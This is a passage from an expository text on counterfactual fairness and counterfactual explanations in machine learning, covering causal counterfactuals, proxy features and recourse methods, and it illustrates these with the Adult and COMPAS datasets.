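The correction works only because race has no effect on accidents. If race affects the outcome, directly or through some other feature, the same regression's predictions include that effect and are no longer counterfactually fair. Race probably does affect the COMPAS label. Kusner and colleagues describe a city where housing is segregated by race and some neighbourhoods have more police, and therefore more arrests, whatever the residents do. In such a city, even a perfect prediction of who will be arrested is counterfactually unfair.

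Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They think a predictor should predict the part of the outcome that race did not cause, and that this makes the conflict between equal error rates and equal predictive values irrelevant, since both measures compare predictions with the recorded outcome. A court that wants to know who will be rearrested could reject the definition because of this consequence.

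Not every effect of an attribute has to count as unfair. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, rejected a larger share of female applicants than of male applicants, and women tended to apply to courses with higher rejection rates. Kusner and colleagues argue that if the women chose their courses freely, the university need not correct for those choices. They offer a version of their fairness definition that holds some features at their actual values and recomputes the others. Holding every other feature fixed gives the attribute flip, and holding none fixed gives the full causal test. Which features to hold fixed depends on which effects of race or sex one considers unfair.

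### Other lives for the people in Adult and COMPAS

Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, computed causal counterfactuals for individuals in Adult. Their causal graph, taken from earlier studies, starts with sex, age and nationality. These affect marital status and education, and then type of employer, occupation and weekly hours. One case is a married, non-American woman aged 38 or older who works in sales without pay.

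| Version of the record | Education | Employer | Occupation | Weekly hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual woman | High school | Works without pay | Sales | 25 |
| As a man | High school | Private | Sales | 30.3 |
| As an American woman | High school or some college | Private | Sales | 28.8 |
| As an American man | Some college or bachelor's | Private | Cleaner | 36.2 |

The classifier in this study did not use sex, age or nationality, so changing those attributes alone could not have changed the woman's prediction. The causal counterfactuals change features that it did use, sometimes in surprising ways. In the counterfactual where she is an American man, she has more education but works as a cleaner. It is hard to tell whether this reflects the 1994 labour market or an error in the estimated equations.

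Other methods convert a whole group at once. The software package fairadapt, by Plečko and Meinshausen, preserves each person's rank. A woman who works longer hours than 30% of women receives the hours that exceed those of 30% of men. If F₀ and F₁ give the share of women and of men at or below a value, then a woman's value x becomes

x* = F₁⁻¹(F₀(x)).

The program goes through the features in the order of the causal graph. For each later feature, it ranks the woman among women who share her values on that feature's causes, then looks up the value at the same rank among men who share her converted values on those causes.

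FlipTest, which Black and colleagues introduced in 2020, needs no causal graph. It uses optimal transport rather than attribute flips, despite its name. This technique matches one whole group to another so that the total distance between matched people is as small as possible. A woman's counterfactual is the man, or blend of men, she is matched with. The method therefore compares groups more than it makes claims about causes. For instance, it can make a person older or younger, although sex and race do not cause age.

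*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its sequential transport method follows a causal graph, as fairadapt does, but converts each feature with a one-dimensional transport map. Categories such as occupation have no ranks for a map to preserve, so the method estimates how likely each category is for a man with the woman's converted features and draws one at random. Because her counterfactual occupation is partly random, an average over many women is more informative than any single counterfactual.

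The researchers compared the methods on both datasets. For Adult, they assumed that sex affects marital status, education, type of employer, hours, occupation and income, but not age or country of birth. For COMPAS, their graph covers race, age, sex, three counts of juvenile offences, prior offences and charge degree. They trained two logistic regressions on each dataset, one with the protected attribute and one without, and measured how much the average prediction changed for women "as men" and for non-white defendants "as white". The table gives the changes in percentage points.

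| Group and model | Attribute flip | Optimal transport | fairadapt | Sequential transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, chance of high income, model uses sex | +5 | +17 | +24 | +29 |
| Women, chance of high income, model omits sex | 0 | +12 | +20 | +25 |
| Non-white defendants, risk of reoffending, model uses race | +2 | −7 | −2 | +2 |
| Non-white defendants, risk of reoffending, model omits race | 0 | −9 | −5 | 0 |

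Under all three conversions, women in the Adult dataset would receive much better predictions as men, and removing sex from the model barely reduces this difference. Changing just the sex entry captures only a small part of the difference, even when the model uses sex.

The size of the effect is much less certain. In the sample described in *Adult Dataset*, a web chapter that accompanies the paper, 54 of 662 women (8%) and 400 of 1,338 men (30%) had high incomes. A logistic regression that uses sex gives each group an average prediction close to its actual share, so the women's average should rise by about 22 percentage points if their records came to match the men's. Sequential transport raises it by 29 points, which puts it above the men's average. Estimation error is the most likely reason. The chapter's printed output also lists age and country of birth among the features the program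 converts, though the assumed graph has no arrow from sex to either.

On COMPAS, the methods differ even in the direction of the effect. For the model that uses race, optimal transport and fairadapt imply that non-white defendants would have received lower risk predictions as white people, while sequential transport implies slightly higher ones. This group of 4,760 includes 3,696 Black defendants by ProPublica's counts, so the results are not specific to Black defendants. Changing only the race entry also raises the average predicted risk by 2 points, whereas the same change lowered it for the woman in DiCE's table. The two results come from different models, and predictions can fall for some individuals even when the average rises.

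Building a counterfactually fair model for these datasets is harder than testing one. Kusner and colleagues' simplest method uses only features that the attribute does not affect. In the Adult graph above, with sex as the attribute, that leaves age and country of birth. The alternative is to predict from estimates of U. In their test on law-school data, this raised the typical error in predicted first-year grades from 0.87 to about 0.92.

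### Whether a person's race or sex could have been different

Several scholars doubt that "had she been white" describes anything definite, even though it looks like the same kind of statement as "had she had nine priors". Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that counterfactual models of causation are the wrong way to detect discrimination, in both law and social science. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann extended the argument to causal graphs in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (2020).

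They begin by distinguishing what causes something from what it consists of. A person's religious status consists of beliefs, practices and doctrines, rather than being caused by them. In their view, sex and race consist of social practices in the same way. A causal graph instead treats such practices as separate from sex. In a graph of Berkeley's admissions, an arrow from sex to choice of department implies that sex on its own can bring about the choice, through a mechanism that one could remove while leaving the rest of the graph intact. But if steering women towards certain subjects is part of what makes sex the social category it is, removing that arrow changes what "sex" means everywhere else in the graph, and the calculation no longer concerns the original category.

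This argument applies readily to the Adult graph. The graph shows marriage, occupation and working hours as effects of sex, but expectations about marriage and work were plausibly part of what being a woman in America in 1994 consisted of.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what kind of thing race must be for a sentence like "if Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" to be true or false. They consider three views.

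| View of race | Why it fits badly with changing someone's race, according to Kasirzadeh and Smart |
|---|---|
| Race is a biological trait | One could imagine swapping the trait, but science has discredited the view |
| Race does not exist | There is nothing to change |
| History, power and social forces created race | Race is not a trait that a person simply has, and the concept serves to fight injustice, so it arguably can't vary apart from that purpose |

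They conclude that anyone who uses such counterfactuals is probably committed to the biological view, whether they know it or not.

The step about social creation is the weakest. Governments and banks created money, and people still reason sensibly about what they would do with more of it. One can likewise ask what would have happened to Nora if the people around her had classified her differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's argument is harder to answer this way because it rests on race and sex being made up of the things that the graph lists as their effects, rather than on their being social products.

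Kasirzadeh and Smart also object that such sentences depend on a vague idea of similarity. On a standard account, "if X had happened, Y would have happened" is true when Y happens in the possible worlds most like ours in which X happens. Philosophers have long argued over the example "if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust". The sentence seems true, but the account appears to make it false, because a world where the button failed would be far more like ours than one destroyed by nuclear war. There is even less agreement about which worlds are close to ours when the change is to a person's race. In part of their criticism, Kasirzadeh and Smart assume that everything about a person except race stays the same, which fits the flip better than counterfactual fairness. But they also ask how anyone would know which features don't depend on race, and that question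 applies to every causal counterfactual in this section.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of these doubts. They regard "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, each of which might be possible even though nobody could make them all together. They also argue that claims of unfairness need causes, because it is hard to say what the unfairness consists of unless being Black leads, through some chain of events, to worse outcomes. If a mother's race helps to determine her child's, they say, the mother's race should count as protected too. On that view, the Broward woman in the counterfactual would also have a white mother, and perhaps a different home and school.

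Another reply is that researchers can alter the perception of race instead of race itself, as in experiments that vary the names on job applications. Kasirzadeh and Smart answer that there is no agreed perception of race either, and that one must say what race is before saying what people perceive.

For an attribute flip, the reply seems good enough. A model receives a defendant's race only as an entry in a column, and changing that entry requires no view about what race is. The reply is much weaker for causal counterfactuals. A new name on an application changes what one employer believes on one day, but not the applicant's schooling or work history. Changing those would require changing how parents, teachers, police and employers perceived the person from birth, which is close to imagining a different life.

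### What the data cannot settle

Someone who accepts all of Kusner and colleagues' replies still has to choose a causal graph. Researchers rely on judgement to draw the graphs for Adult and COMPAS, and they can test only parts of them against the data.

Researchers can sometimes test whether a missing arrow is justified. The Adult graph has no arrow between occupation and weekly hours. If the background factors are independent, as is usually assumed, this implies that occupation is unrelated to hours among people of the same sex, age, country of birth, marital status and education. Adult has a column for each of these, so a researcher could check whether farmers and office clerks who match on all five work the same hours.

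The direction of an arrow is often harder to test. The same graph has an arrow from marital status to education, although many people finish their education before they marry. Fernandes Machado and colleagues show with simulated data that direction can matter. In one simulation, a person scored 18.2%. That person's counterfactual in the other group scored 61.4% if one feature caused the other, and 56.3% if the causation was reversed. In another simulation, where the two features were independent within each group, adding a false arrow in either direction hardly changed the counterfactual.

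Even a correct causal graph does not determine the equations relating its variables, as an example by von Kügelgen and colleagues shows. Each person has a hidden factor U, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance. In one group the recorded feature X equals U, and in the other it equals 1 − U. A model that does not use group membership gives the good prediction to everyone whose X is 1. Half of each group gets it, and changing only the group entry in a person's record never changes the prediction. Yet every person would have received the opposite prediction had they belonged to the other group.

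Suppose instead that X equals U in both groups. Nobody's prediction would have changed had they belonged to the other group, so the model is counterfactually fair. The two worlds produce identical data, and even an impossible experiment that assigned people to groups at random would give the same results in both.

Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that structural equations are generally unfalsifiable for this reason, and say researchers should treat them as provisional conjectures. They later developed a way to make a predictor approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. This reduces the risk of choosing the wrong model from those considered, but doesn't help if none of them is right.

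ProPublica's file contains only people whom the police arrested. If a Black defendant would not have been arrested if he were white, his causal counterfactual has no COMPAS record. A method that matches him to white defendants will give him one anyway.

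## When the explanation names a stand-in for race or sex

If a model doesn't use race or sex as an input, changing only a person's recorded race or sex can't change its prediction. Lenders commonly leave these features out because the law forbids basing decisions on them, an approach researchers call fairness through unawareness. It often does little to narrow the differences between groups, as Goethals and colleagues found when they retrained a random forest on Adult without the sex feature.

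*Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual explanation that other features carry the same information. A first name on a résumé can reveal an applicant's sex, and so can a combination of details that reveal little separately, such as the pages in a browsing history. In Adult, the family relationship column includes the value "husband", which only men have. A model trained without the sex feature can give "husband" much of the weight it would otherwise give "male".

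Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection*, measured how much information about sex remains in Adult after the sex column is removed. They trained a classifier to guess sex from other features, and it was right for 85% of the people in the test data, compared with about 68% for always guessing "man". They then cut the data to six features (education, occupation, type of employer, weekly hours, capital gains and capital losses), none of which had a strong correlation with a protected attribute. The classifier was still right for 74%.

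Removing a protected attribute can even widen the gap between groups. In the Portuguese school data that Goethals and colleagues used, girls had better average marks than boys, overall and within each of the two schools, but they more often attended the school with the lower marks. Removing the sex feature increased the boys' lead in above-average predictions from 4.3 to 11.5 percentage points. The feature had apparently offset part of what girls lost because of their school.

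### Comparing the features that reverse decisions

When a model has no entry for sex, an auditor can look at which other features reverse its decisions, and whether they differ between women and men. Goethals and colleagues built their measure, PreCoF, for this purpose. For each feature j, it starts with the people in a group g who received the unfavourable prediction:

CoF(j, g) = the share of them whose prediction reverses when feature j alone changes.

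PreCoF is the difference between the two groups:

PreCoF(j) = CoF(j, protected group) − CoF(j, other group).

The search tries a fixed list of values for every feature. For numeric features, these are the values that divide the data into tenths. For categorical features, they are the most common values, up to ten. The search doesn't use a distance function to rank explanations, so a developer can't choose a function that hides a feature.

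The researchers illustrate the measure with ten invented pupils and a model that fails anyone who attends School 2 or has a low IQ.

| Pupils | School | IQ | Prediction | Single change that reverses a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 boys | 1 | High | Pass | |
| 1 boy | 1 | Low | Fail | IQ |
| 1 boy | 2 | High | Fail | School |
| 1 boy | 2 | Low | Fail | None |
| 1 girl | 1 | High | Pass | |
| 4 girls | 2 | High | Fail | School |

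Changing the school reverses the prediction for all four girls predicted to fail and 1/3 of the boys predicted to fail, so the PreCoF of school is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3. For IQ, it is 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. The model doesn't take sex as an input, yet it predicts that four of the five girls will fail, two of whom actually passed.

The pupils also have hobbies, and no boy shares a hobby with a girl. A pupil's hobby therefore reveals their sex, but the PreCoF of hobby is zero because the model doesn't use it. An older measure, by Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders, estimates how much of the gap between groups a chosen feature can account for. It attributes the whole gap between these boys and girls to their hobbies, since any difference between the sexes is also a difference between hobbies. A school could use that result to excuse the gap, even though hobbies had no effect on any prediction.

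On Adult, marital status had the highest PreCoF for women. Women were far more likely than men to receive the explanations "married to a civilian spouse" and "husband". A woman recorded as a husband is not a plausible counterfactual, but Goethals and colleagues deliberately allow such records. To show why, they imagine a hiring dataset in which all the men are tall and all the women are short. If the search allowed only plausible records, no woman could receive the explanation that she would have got the job if she were taller, and the model's use of height would stay hidden.

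They then removed marital status as well as sex and trained the forest again.

| Features removed | Men predicted to have a high income | Women predicted to have a high income | Gap | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.2% | 7.3% | 0.170 | 86.28% |
| Sex | 24.2% | 7.1% | 0.171 | 86.23% |
| Sex and marital status | 23.6% | 6.8% | 0.168 | 86.30% |

The gap barely moved, but as the researchers describe it, the third forest still had the relationship column, whose values "husband" and "wife" identify married people. The result therefore doesn't show that marital status was unimportant. Removing a proxy worked much better in data on young offenders in Catalonia, where the protected attribute was being a foreigner and the proxy was national group. Without either, the gap in favourable predictions fell from 17.5 percentage points to about 1, and accuracy fell from 72.0% to 70.8%.

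"Husband" combines being married with being male, so its appearance in women's explanations doesn't show which of the two raised the prediction. An auditor could try "wife" instead. If "wife" reversed women's predictions as often as "husband" did, that would suggest the model was responding to marriage, and women would get fewer high-income predictions because a smaller share of women than men in Adult are married. In Yu and colleagues' example, the Black cleaner's high-income prediction returned when "husband" was changed to "wife", which suggests that marriage can raise the prediction in at least one model.

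PreCoF can miss a proxy that affects many people's scores. In another test, Goethals and colleagues randomly assigned a sex to bank customers, added a feature linked to both sex and the outcome, and trained a small decision tree without sex. The added feature had a large effect on the scores but never moved anyone across the decision threshold of 0.5, so PreCoF did not report it. With a threshold of 0.7 or 0.8, PreCoF ranked it first. The measure also becomes distorted when one group's scores are closer to the threshold than the other's. This happened on COMPAS, where every feature reversed decisions more often for defendants who were not African-American.

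### Guessing the sex of the altered record

Cornacchia and colleagues look at the whole altered record instead of one feature at a time. Their longer paper, *Auditing fairness under unawareness through counterfactual reasoning* (Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues, 2023), explains the method with the example of Mary, a woman whose loan application a model has rejected. The model does not take sex as an input. A search produces seven altered versions of her record that would get the loan, and a separate classifier predicts the sex of the person in each. It classifies five as men, so Mary's "counterfactual flips" score is 5/7, or 71%.

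(Despite the similar name, this is different from an attribute flip, since nobody changes an entry for sex.)

The researchers take it as a sign that the model discriminates when rejected women's counterfactuals usually look male but rejected men's rarely look female. They used DiCE to request 100 counterfactuals for each rejected person in three datasets, none of them COMPAS. The table gives the range across seven ordinary models for counterfactuals found with DiCE's genetic search, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate records.

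| Dataset | Disadvantaged group's counterfactuals that appear to belong to the other group | Advantaged group's counterfactuals that appear to belong to the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | Women: 77–81% | Men: 7–10% |
| Adult, six features only | Women: 37–95% | Men: 3–19% |
| Crime in American communities | Non-white: 78–85% | White: 4–8% |
| German credit | Women: 0–71% | Men: 29–39% |

The German results are too erratic to use. The test set had only 100 people, and in the longer paper the women's scores for each model came from at most two women.

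The Adult figures are steadier, but they may simply reflect the fact that most high earners in the data are men. In the test data, 954 of the 1,121 people with high incomes were men, or 85%. If a search replaced each rejected woman with a high earner picked at random, about 85% of the replacements would be men, whichever model had rejected the women. When Cornacchia and colleagues had DiCE choose counterfactuals from real records in the dataset, the women's scores were 84–86%. A high score by itself therefore can't show that the model added to the inequality already in the data.

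The search method matters too. One model was trained with adversarial debiasing, in which a second network tries to infer people's sex from the model's predictions and the model learns to prevent this. For this model, women's and men's scores on Adult differed by 8 percentage points with the genetic search and by 54 points with the search among real records.

Relying on guessed sex is also a problem because a model can be fair to the guessed groups and unfair to the real ones, as *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves. For example, four equally large occupations might be 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% male. A classifier that uses only occupation would label everyone in the first two as men and everyone in the other two as women. If a lender accepts everyone in the 90% and 40% occupations and no one else, it accepts half of the people labeled men and half of those labeled women, but 65%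 of the actual men and 35% of the actual women.

Cornacchia and colleagues also looked for the changes that made altered records seem more male. In the version of Adult with six features, the strongest were longer working hours and more education, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.54. These are also the most ordinary suggestions for earning more. Raising a woman's hours from 30 to 50 a week may make the classifier more likely to label her record as male, but a model that gives weight to long hours isn't necessarily using them to infer her sex.

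### The same decision for different reasons

A model could give men and women equally good results while judging them on different things. A lender might approve men mainly for their credit scores and women mainly for their employment histories, and the usual group fairness measures would not detect it. Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, argue that this would be unlawful disparate treatment under American credit law even if approval rates were equal. They tested how common such differences in reasoning are in models trained to satisfy fairness measures.

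Their "counterfactual" is a real person from the other group, someone with the same true outcome and the most similar financial features. In Adult, those features were capital gains, capital losses, weekly hours and occupation. For each person in a pair, a standard attribution method called integrated gradients estimates how much each feature raised or lowered the score compared with an average record. The researchers scale each list of contributions to length 1, giving g for the person and g̃ for the match, and compute

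score = ½ · ‖g − g̃‖ = sin(θ/2),

where θ is the angle between the two lists. The score is 0 when the features contribute in the same proportions and 1 when the contributions are exactly opposite.

The researchers trained neural networks on Adult, German credit, American mortgage applications from 2024, and 10,000 synthetic records. Three of the Adult models show the main result.

| Model trained on Adult | Gap in error rates between men and women | Average score | Pairs with the same prediction for different reasons |
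|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.124 | 0.478 | 67.8% |
| Trained for equal error rates | 0.048 | 0.600 | 93.4% |
| Also trained for similar explanations | 0.062 | 0.083 | 1.0% |

The second model comes close to equal error rates, but its explanations differ more within pairs than the unconstrained model's do. The researchers trained the third model, their own, with a penalty for differences between the explanations in a pair. Its F1 score was slightly lower than the unconstrained model's, at 0.656 compared with 0.678. On the mortgage data, about half of the pairs had the same prediction for different reasons under every other method, compared with 1% under theirs.

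Two people can have different explanations even when a model applies the same rule to both. Suppose a model gives working hours and education equal weight for everyone. A man and a woman both work long hours, but he has an average education and she has a master's degree. His contributions from hours and education are 1 and 0, and hers are 1 and 1. The angle between them is 45 degrees, which gives a score of 0.38, not far below the unconstrained model's 0.478 on Adult. Popoola and Sheppard did not match people on education or marital status in Adult because they considered both possible proxies, so their pairs could easily differ in this way.

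They acknowledge that differences between matched people can raise the score of a model that treats groups identically. This effect seems to matter a good deal in the synthetic data, where the true outcome depended only on financial features unrelated to group. The unconstrained model ranked people by outcome almost perfectly, yet 39% of pairs still counted as having the same prediction for different reasons. The percentages also depend on how large a difference in explanation counts as "different reasons".

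Their third model may have achieved its low score partly by ignoring features on which the pairs differed. Whether that makes it fairer depends on whether those features were legitimate reasons for a decision. The researchers had to decide which features were legitimate before they could match people, and their choices for Adult are debatable. They counted occupation as a legitimate financial feature and education as a possible proxy for sex, but occupation could also be a proxy, since men and women often do different jobs.

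### When a proxy is justified

Goethals and colleagues leave such choices to policymakers and courts, and their measure follows the legal idea of indirect discrimination. Unlike direct discrimination, this involves a neutral criterion that puts a protected group at a substantial disadvantage, and it can be lawful if the criterion is necessary and proportionate. They credit Wachter and colleagues with the example of height, which an employer might reasonably consider when hiring firefighters but which would only be a proxy for sex when hiring a chief executive.

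American law makes a similar distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact. In lending, according to Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a company whose model produces unequal results can look for a less discriminatory alternative. But some argue that the company need not adopt an alternative that fails to meet its business objective, for example by being less accurate. Sharma, who works for the lending company Upstart, is mainly concerned with how lenders can identify proxies consistently. Many lenders now use both judgement and correlations to sort features into green, yellow and red lists.

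Sharma's test flags a feature if any of its values, or any range of them, reveals too much about group membership. If a group makes up a share π of the data, the test flags the feature when the group's share at some value reaches

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ),

where B is the strength of evidence that the lender chooses to treat as too much. With B = 19 and a group that makes up half the data, the threshold is 95%. "Husband" in Adult exceeds any such threshold, because everyone with that value is a man. The rest of the relationship column may reveal much less. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) likewise defines proxies in a way that lets a feature act as one only in certain contexts. But that definition relies on background knowledge linking the feature to the protected attribute, so it can't find a proxy that nobody has thought to describe.

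A feature can reveal group membership and still be a good reason for a decision. Sharma reports that lenders generally accept credit scores, even though the scores differ between demographic groups. The US Federal Reserve defines a proxy more narrowly, as a feature that predicts the outcome solely because of its association with a group. To apply this definition to marital status in Adult, one could compare the incomes of married and unmarried women. If the married women earned more, marriage would predict income in some way that didn't depend on identifying men.

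Marital status predicts income in Adult. Ceccon and colleagues report that 44.5% of married people and 6.7% of unmarried people earned more than $50,000. Whether that justifies using it depends on what the prediction is for. A tax office estimating next year's revenue has a fairly good reason to include it. An employer setting salaries does not, because being married doesn't make someone better at a job. A lender in the United States generally can't use it, because credit law makes marital status itself a protected characteristic.

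A company that defended the feature as necessary would also have to show what it would lose without it. Cornacchia and colleagues trained models on a six-feature version of Adult that leaves out sex, race, age, marital status and relationship. The accuracy of their best model fell from 87.0% to 83.8%. Removing marital status alone would probably reduce accuracy less. As a compromise, Sharma suggests altering a feature instead of removing it. For example, a long credit history can reveal that an applicant is old, but a lender could cap its recorded length and keep most of the useful information.

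Prior arrests in COMPAS are a harder case because they partly record what a person did but also correlate with group membership. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes research in which people distinguished between features that reflect criminal behaviour and features that merely correlate with group membership. Ceccon and colleagues note that policing tends to target poorer neighbourhoods, which biases American crime data against Black people.

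A Black defendant could have a longer arrest record than a white defendant who behaved in the same way, but prior arrests probably would not count as a proxy under either definition. Black defendants make up 51% of the usual COMPAS file, so with B = 19, Sharma's test would flag prior arrests only if about 95% of the defendants in some range of arrest counts were Black. Prior arrests presumably also help to predict rearrest among white defendants alone, so they would not meet the Federal Reserve's definition either.

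If police watch one group more closely both before and after the COMPAS assessment, old arrests will predict new ones partly because of the policing. Prior arrests would then be a proxy for group membership, and rearrest would be a biased label, even though a court could defend the use of prior arrests on the grounds that they predict rearrest. In experiments, Ceccon and colleagues strengthened proxies, changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for the disadvantaged group, and removed members of that group from the training data. Their results suggest that proxies combined with biased labels can cause far more discrimination than having too few training records from that group.

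To subtract the extra priors, as in the invented county, a court would have to know each defendant's group and treat people with identical records differently. Ignoring everyone's arrests for minor offences would avoid both problems. It might also remove some of the bias, because Black people are more likely to be arrested for such offences, according to Goethals and colleagues. If the predictions stayed about as accurate, this would be a less discriminatory alternative in the legal sense. Researchers can't test it with the usual COMPAS features, which give the number of prior offences but not what they were.

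## Advice that nobody can follow

An auditor reads a counterfactual explanation as evidence about a model, but the person it describes will probably read it as advice. Someone denied a loan or bail wants recourse, meaning changes they can make that would reverse the decision, but many counterfactual explanations don't offer it.

The woman from Broward County can't become Caucasian, because people can't change their race. Age and education level can only increase. She can't reduce her prior offences from ten to nine, because they have already happened. Some features also can't change without others changing too. One of DiCE's suggestions for the 22-year-old high-school graduate in Adult was to get married, work 57 hours a week and hold a professional degree while still 22, although earning that degree would take years.

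A distance function doesn't exclude any of these changes. Checking that each value has the right type and is within the range seen in the data removes only the crudest errors, such as the negative counts of prior offences in Nemirovsky and colleagues' comparison.

### How often the nearest record changes a person's age

In *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions*, Karimi, Barthe and colleagues (2020) measured how often the nearest counterfactual changes someone's age. They trained a random forest on 12 features of Adult, including age and sex but not race, and selected 500 people it predicted would have a low income.

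Their method, MACE, translates the forest into a logical formula. A solver, a program that finds solutions to such formulas or proves that there are none, then checks whether any record within a distance of 0.5 (the maximum is 1) would get the other prediction. If there is one, MACE tries 0.25, and if not, 0.75. It keeps halving the range, and 17 checks are enough to find the smallest distance to within 0.00001. Unlike the searches that adjust a record step by step, MACE can't get stuck at a record that is only the best in its neighbourhood.

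The researchers used three distances: the number of changed features, the sum of the changes, and the largest single change. For the last two, they divided each numerical change by the feature's range and counted any change of category as 1. For people whose nearest counterfactual had a different age, they then repeated the search without allowing age to change. In another test, they allowed age to increase but not decrease.

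| Distance | Nearest record changes age | Average increase in distance if age can't change | Nearest record is younger | Average increase in distance if age can't fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed features | 13.2% | 9.0% | 3.6% | 0% |
| Sum of changes | 20.4% | 100.3% | 7.4% | 61.3% |
| Largest single change | 84.4% | 32.8% | 34.2% | 13.9% |

The increases are averages over the affected people only, not over all 500.

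The 84.4% is high largely because that distance counts only the largest change. Once one feature has moved by a tenth of its range, every other feature can move by a tenth of its own range without increasing the distance. Ages in Adult run from 17 to 90, so the solver can then add or remove seven years, whether or not this affects the forest's prediction.

The other two distances count every change, so their results are better evidence that the forest uses age. If the new prediction stayed the same without the change of age, the record without that change would be nearer to the original, and the solver would have returned it instead. So the forest must use age for the 102 people in the second row (20.4% of 500). DiCE's explanations don't support this inference, because they can include changes that don't affect the prediction.

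Still, a person whose nearest counterfactual changes age may have had another way to reverse the prediction. In the first row, the nearest record changed age for 66 people, but 27 of them could have reversed the prediction at the same distance by changing only their occupation or only their capital gains. All 18 people whose nearest record was younger had an equally near alternative that didn't require them to be younger, such as one with a different type of employer or a different level of education.

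Karimi and colleagues conclude that the forest's predictions are strongly correlated with age, which they say the law and society often consider unfair. The doubled distance in the second row supports the claim about correlation, but changing age also adds little to the sum. Ten years add 10/73, or about 0.14, while a new occupation adds 1. The distances can't show whether using age is unfair.

### Rules that exclude impossible changes

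The simplest remedy is a lock, which keeps a feature at its current value. In MACE, a lock on age is one more condition that the altered record has to meet:

x′_age = x_age.

For features that can change in only one direction, an inequality replaces the equality constraint. The constraint x′_age ≥ x_age lets a person's age rise but not fall, and the same kind of constraint works for education. For prior offences, it rules out a lower number, which is the change that would usually help the person.

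These rules treat each feature separately, so they still allow a doctorate at 22. Causal rules link features. Mothilal and colleagues checked DiCE's explanations for Adult against two rules: nobody can lose a degree, and anyone who gains one must get older. Nearly 80% of the explanations changed the person's education, and over a third of those broke a rule, mostly by adding a degree without raising the person's age. Among people who already had a master's degree, a doctorate or a professional degree, about half of the changes to education were infeasible, often because they moved the person to a lower degree.

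The researchers applied these rules as a filter after the search. A filter can discard every explanation a person has received, even when a search that obeyed the rules from the start would have found a good one. The age rule is also lenient because it accepts any increase. It would allow an explanation in which a 22-year-old high-school graduate has a doctorate at 23. *Prediction without Preclusion* (Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues, 2023) includes a stricter kind of rule for credit applicants, in which two more years of account history make the applicant two years older.

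Other methods try to keep the altered record close to the records of real people, on the assumption that combinations found in the data are possible. One, FACE, follows a path through real records until it reaches one with the desired prediction. Others use an autoencoder, a network that compresses each record into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. The search changes those numbers, so features that go together in the data tend to change together.

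A counterfactual taken from a real person's record can still be impossible for someone else to reach. For example, the high earner most similar to a young Black woman might be a white man of 50. With Karimi and colleagues' random forest, the nearest real person with the other prediction had a different age in 78.8% to 95.6% of cases, depending on the distance measure.

Pawelczyk, Bielawski and colleagues used their software library, *CARLA*, to test 11 counterfactual explanation methods on Adult. They counted how often each method changed age, sex or race, which were supposed to stay fixed. When the model was a neural network, DiCE changed an average of 0.17 of these three features per person, while the methods designed to stay near real data changed an average of between 1.28 and 1.82. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because several of those methods have no way to lock a feature.

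The same methods also averaged 5 to 10 unnecessary changes per record, out of 20 features, compared with about 0.5 for DiCE. The researchers identified these by undoing the changes one at a time. So when one of these methods changes a person's race, the change is useless as advice and is also weak evidence that the model uses race.

### Proving that no change would help

With enough rules, some people have no counterfactual left. A search that finds none doesn't prove that none exists, since it may have missed one.

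Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, showed how to settle the question for linear models, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. They define an action set A(x), which contains every change open to a person with record x, and solve

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = y′ and a ∈ A(x),

where a is the change to the record. For a locked feature, the only permitted change is zero. The problem either has a cheapest solution, which becomes the advice, or has no solution, which proves that the person has no recourse. If the features can change independently, the reasoning behind the proof is simple. Set every changeable feature to the most favourable value the person could reach, and if the total still falls short of the threshold, no other combination will do better.

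The way a developer defines a feature can decide whether people have recourse. In one test on credit card customers, Ustun and colleagues found that some had no recourse because the model used whether they had ever defaulted on a loan. The researchers suggest recording recent defaults instead, so that people could recover from an old one. The same idea could apply to defendants, since the number of offences in the past five years falls if a person commits no new offences, while the total number of prior offences never does.

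A poorly chosen action set can still produce bad advice. In a test on loan applicants, Ustun and colleagues allowed every feature to change except age and number of dependants. The suggestions for one 28-year-old included reducing payments made 30 to 59 days late from one to none and increasing those made 60 to 89 days late from none to one. The applicant can't undo a late payment, and a lender is unlikely to want to recommend paying even later.

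Kothari and colleagues extended such proofs to any kind of model, as long as the features take a limited number of values. Their method lists every record a person could reach under the rules, called the reachable set, and runs the model on each. If none gets the desired prediction, the person has no recourse.

They illustrate this with a lender that knows two facts about each of 150 applicants: whether they have applied before, and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change from no to yes but never back. In three of the four groups, most people repay their loans, so the most accurate model approves them. In the fourth, applicants aged 60 or older who have applied before, only 15 of 42 repay, so the model rejects all 42. These applicants can't change either fact, so the 15 who would have repaid can never get a loan, even though no other model using these two facts would be more accurate.

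Kothari and colleagues proved that between 22.2% and 31.3% of rejected applicants in a real home-equity credit dataset had no recourse, depending on the model. They used only rules that hold for everyone, so the true shares are probably higher. With a logistic regression, 22.2% had no recourse under the full rules. When the researchers dropped the rules that link features and enforced only whole numbers and one-way changes, about 99% of rejected applicants appeared to have recourse.

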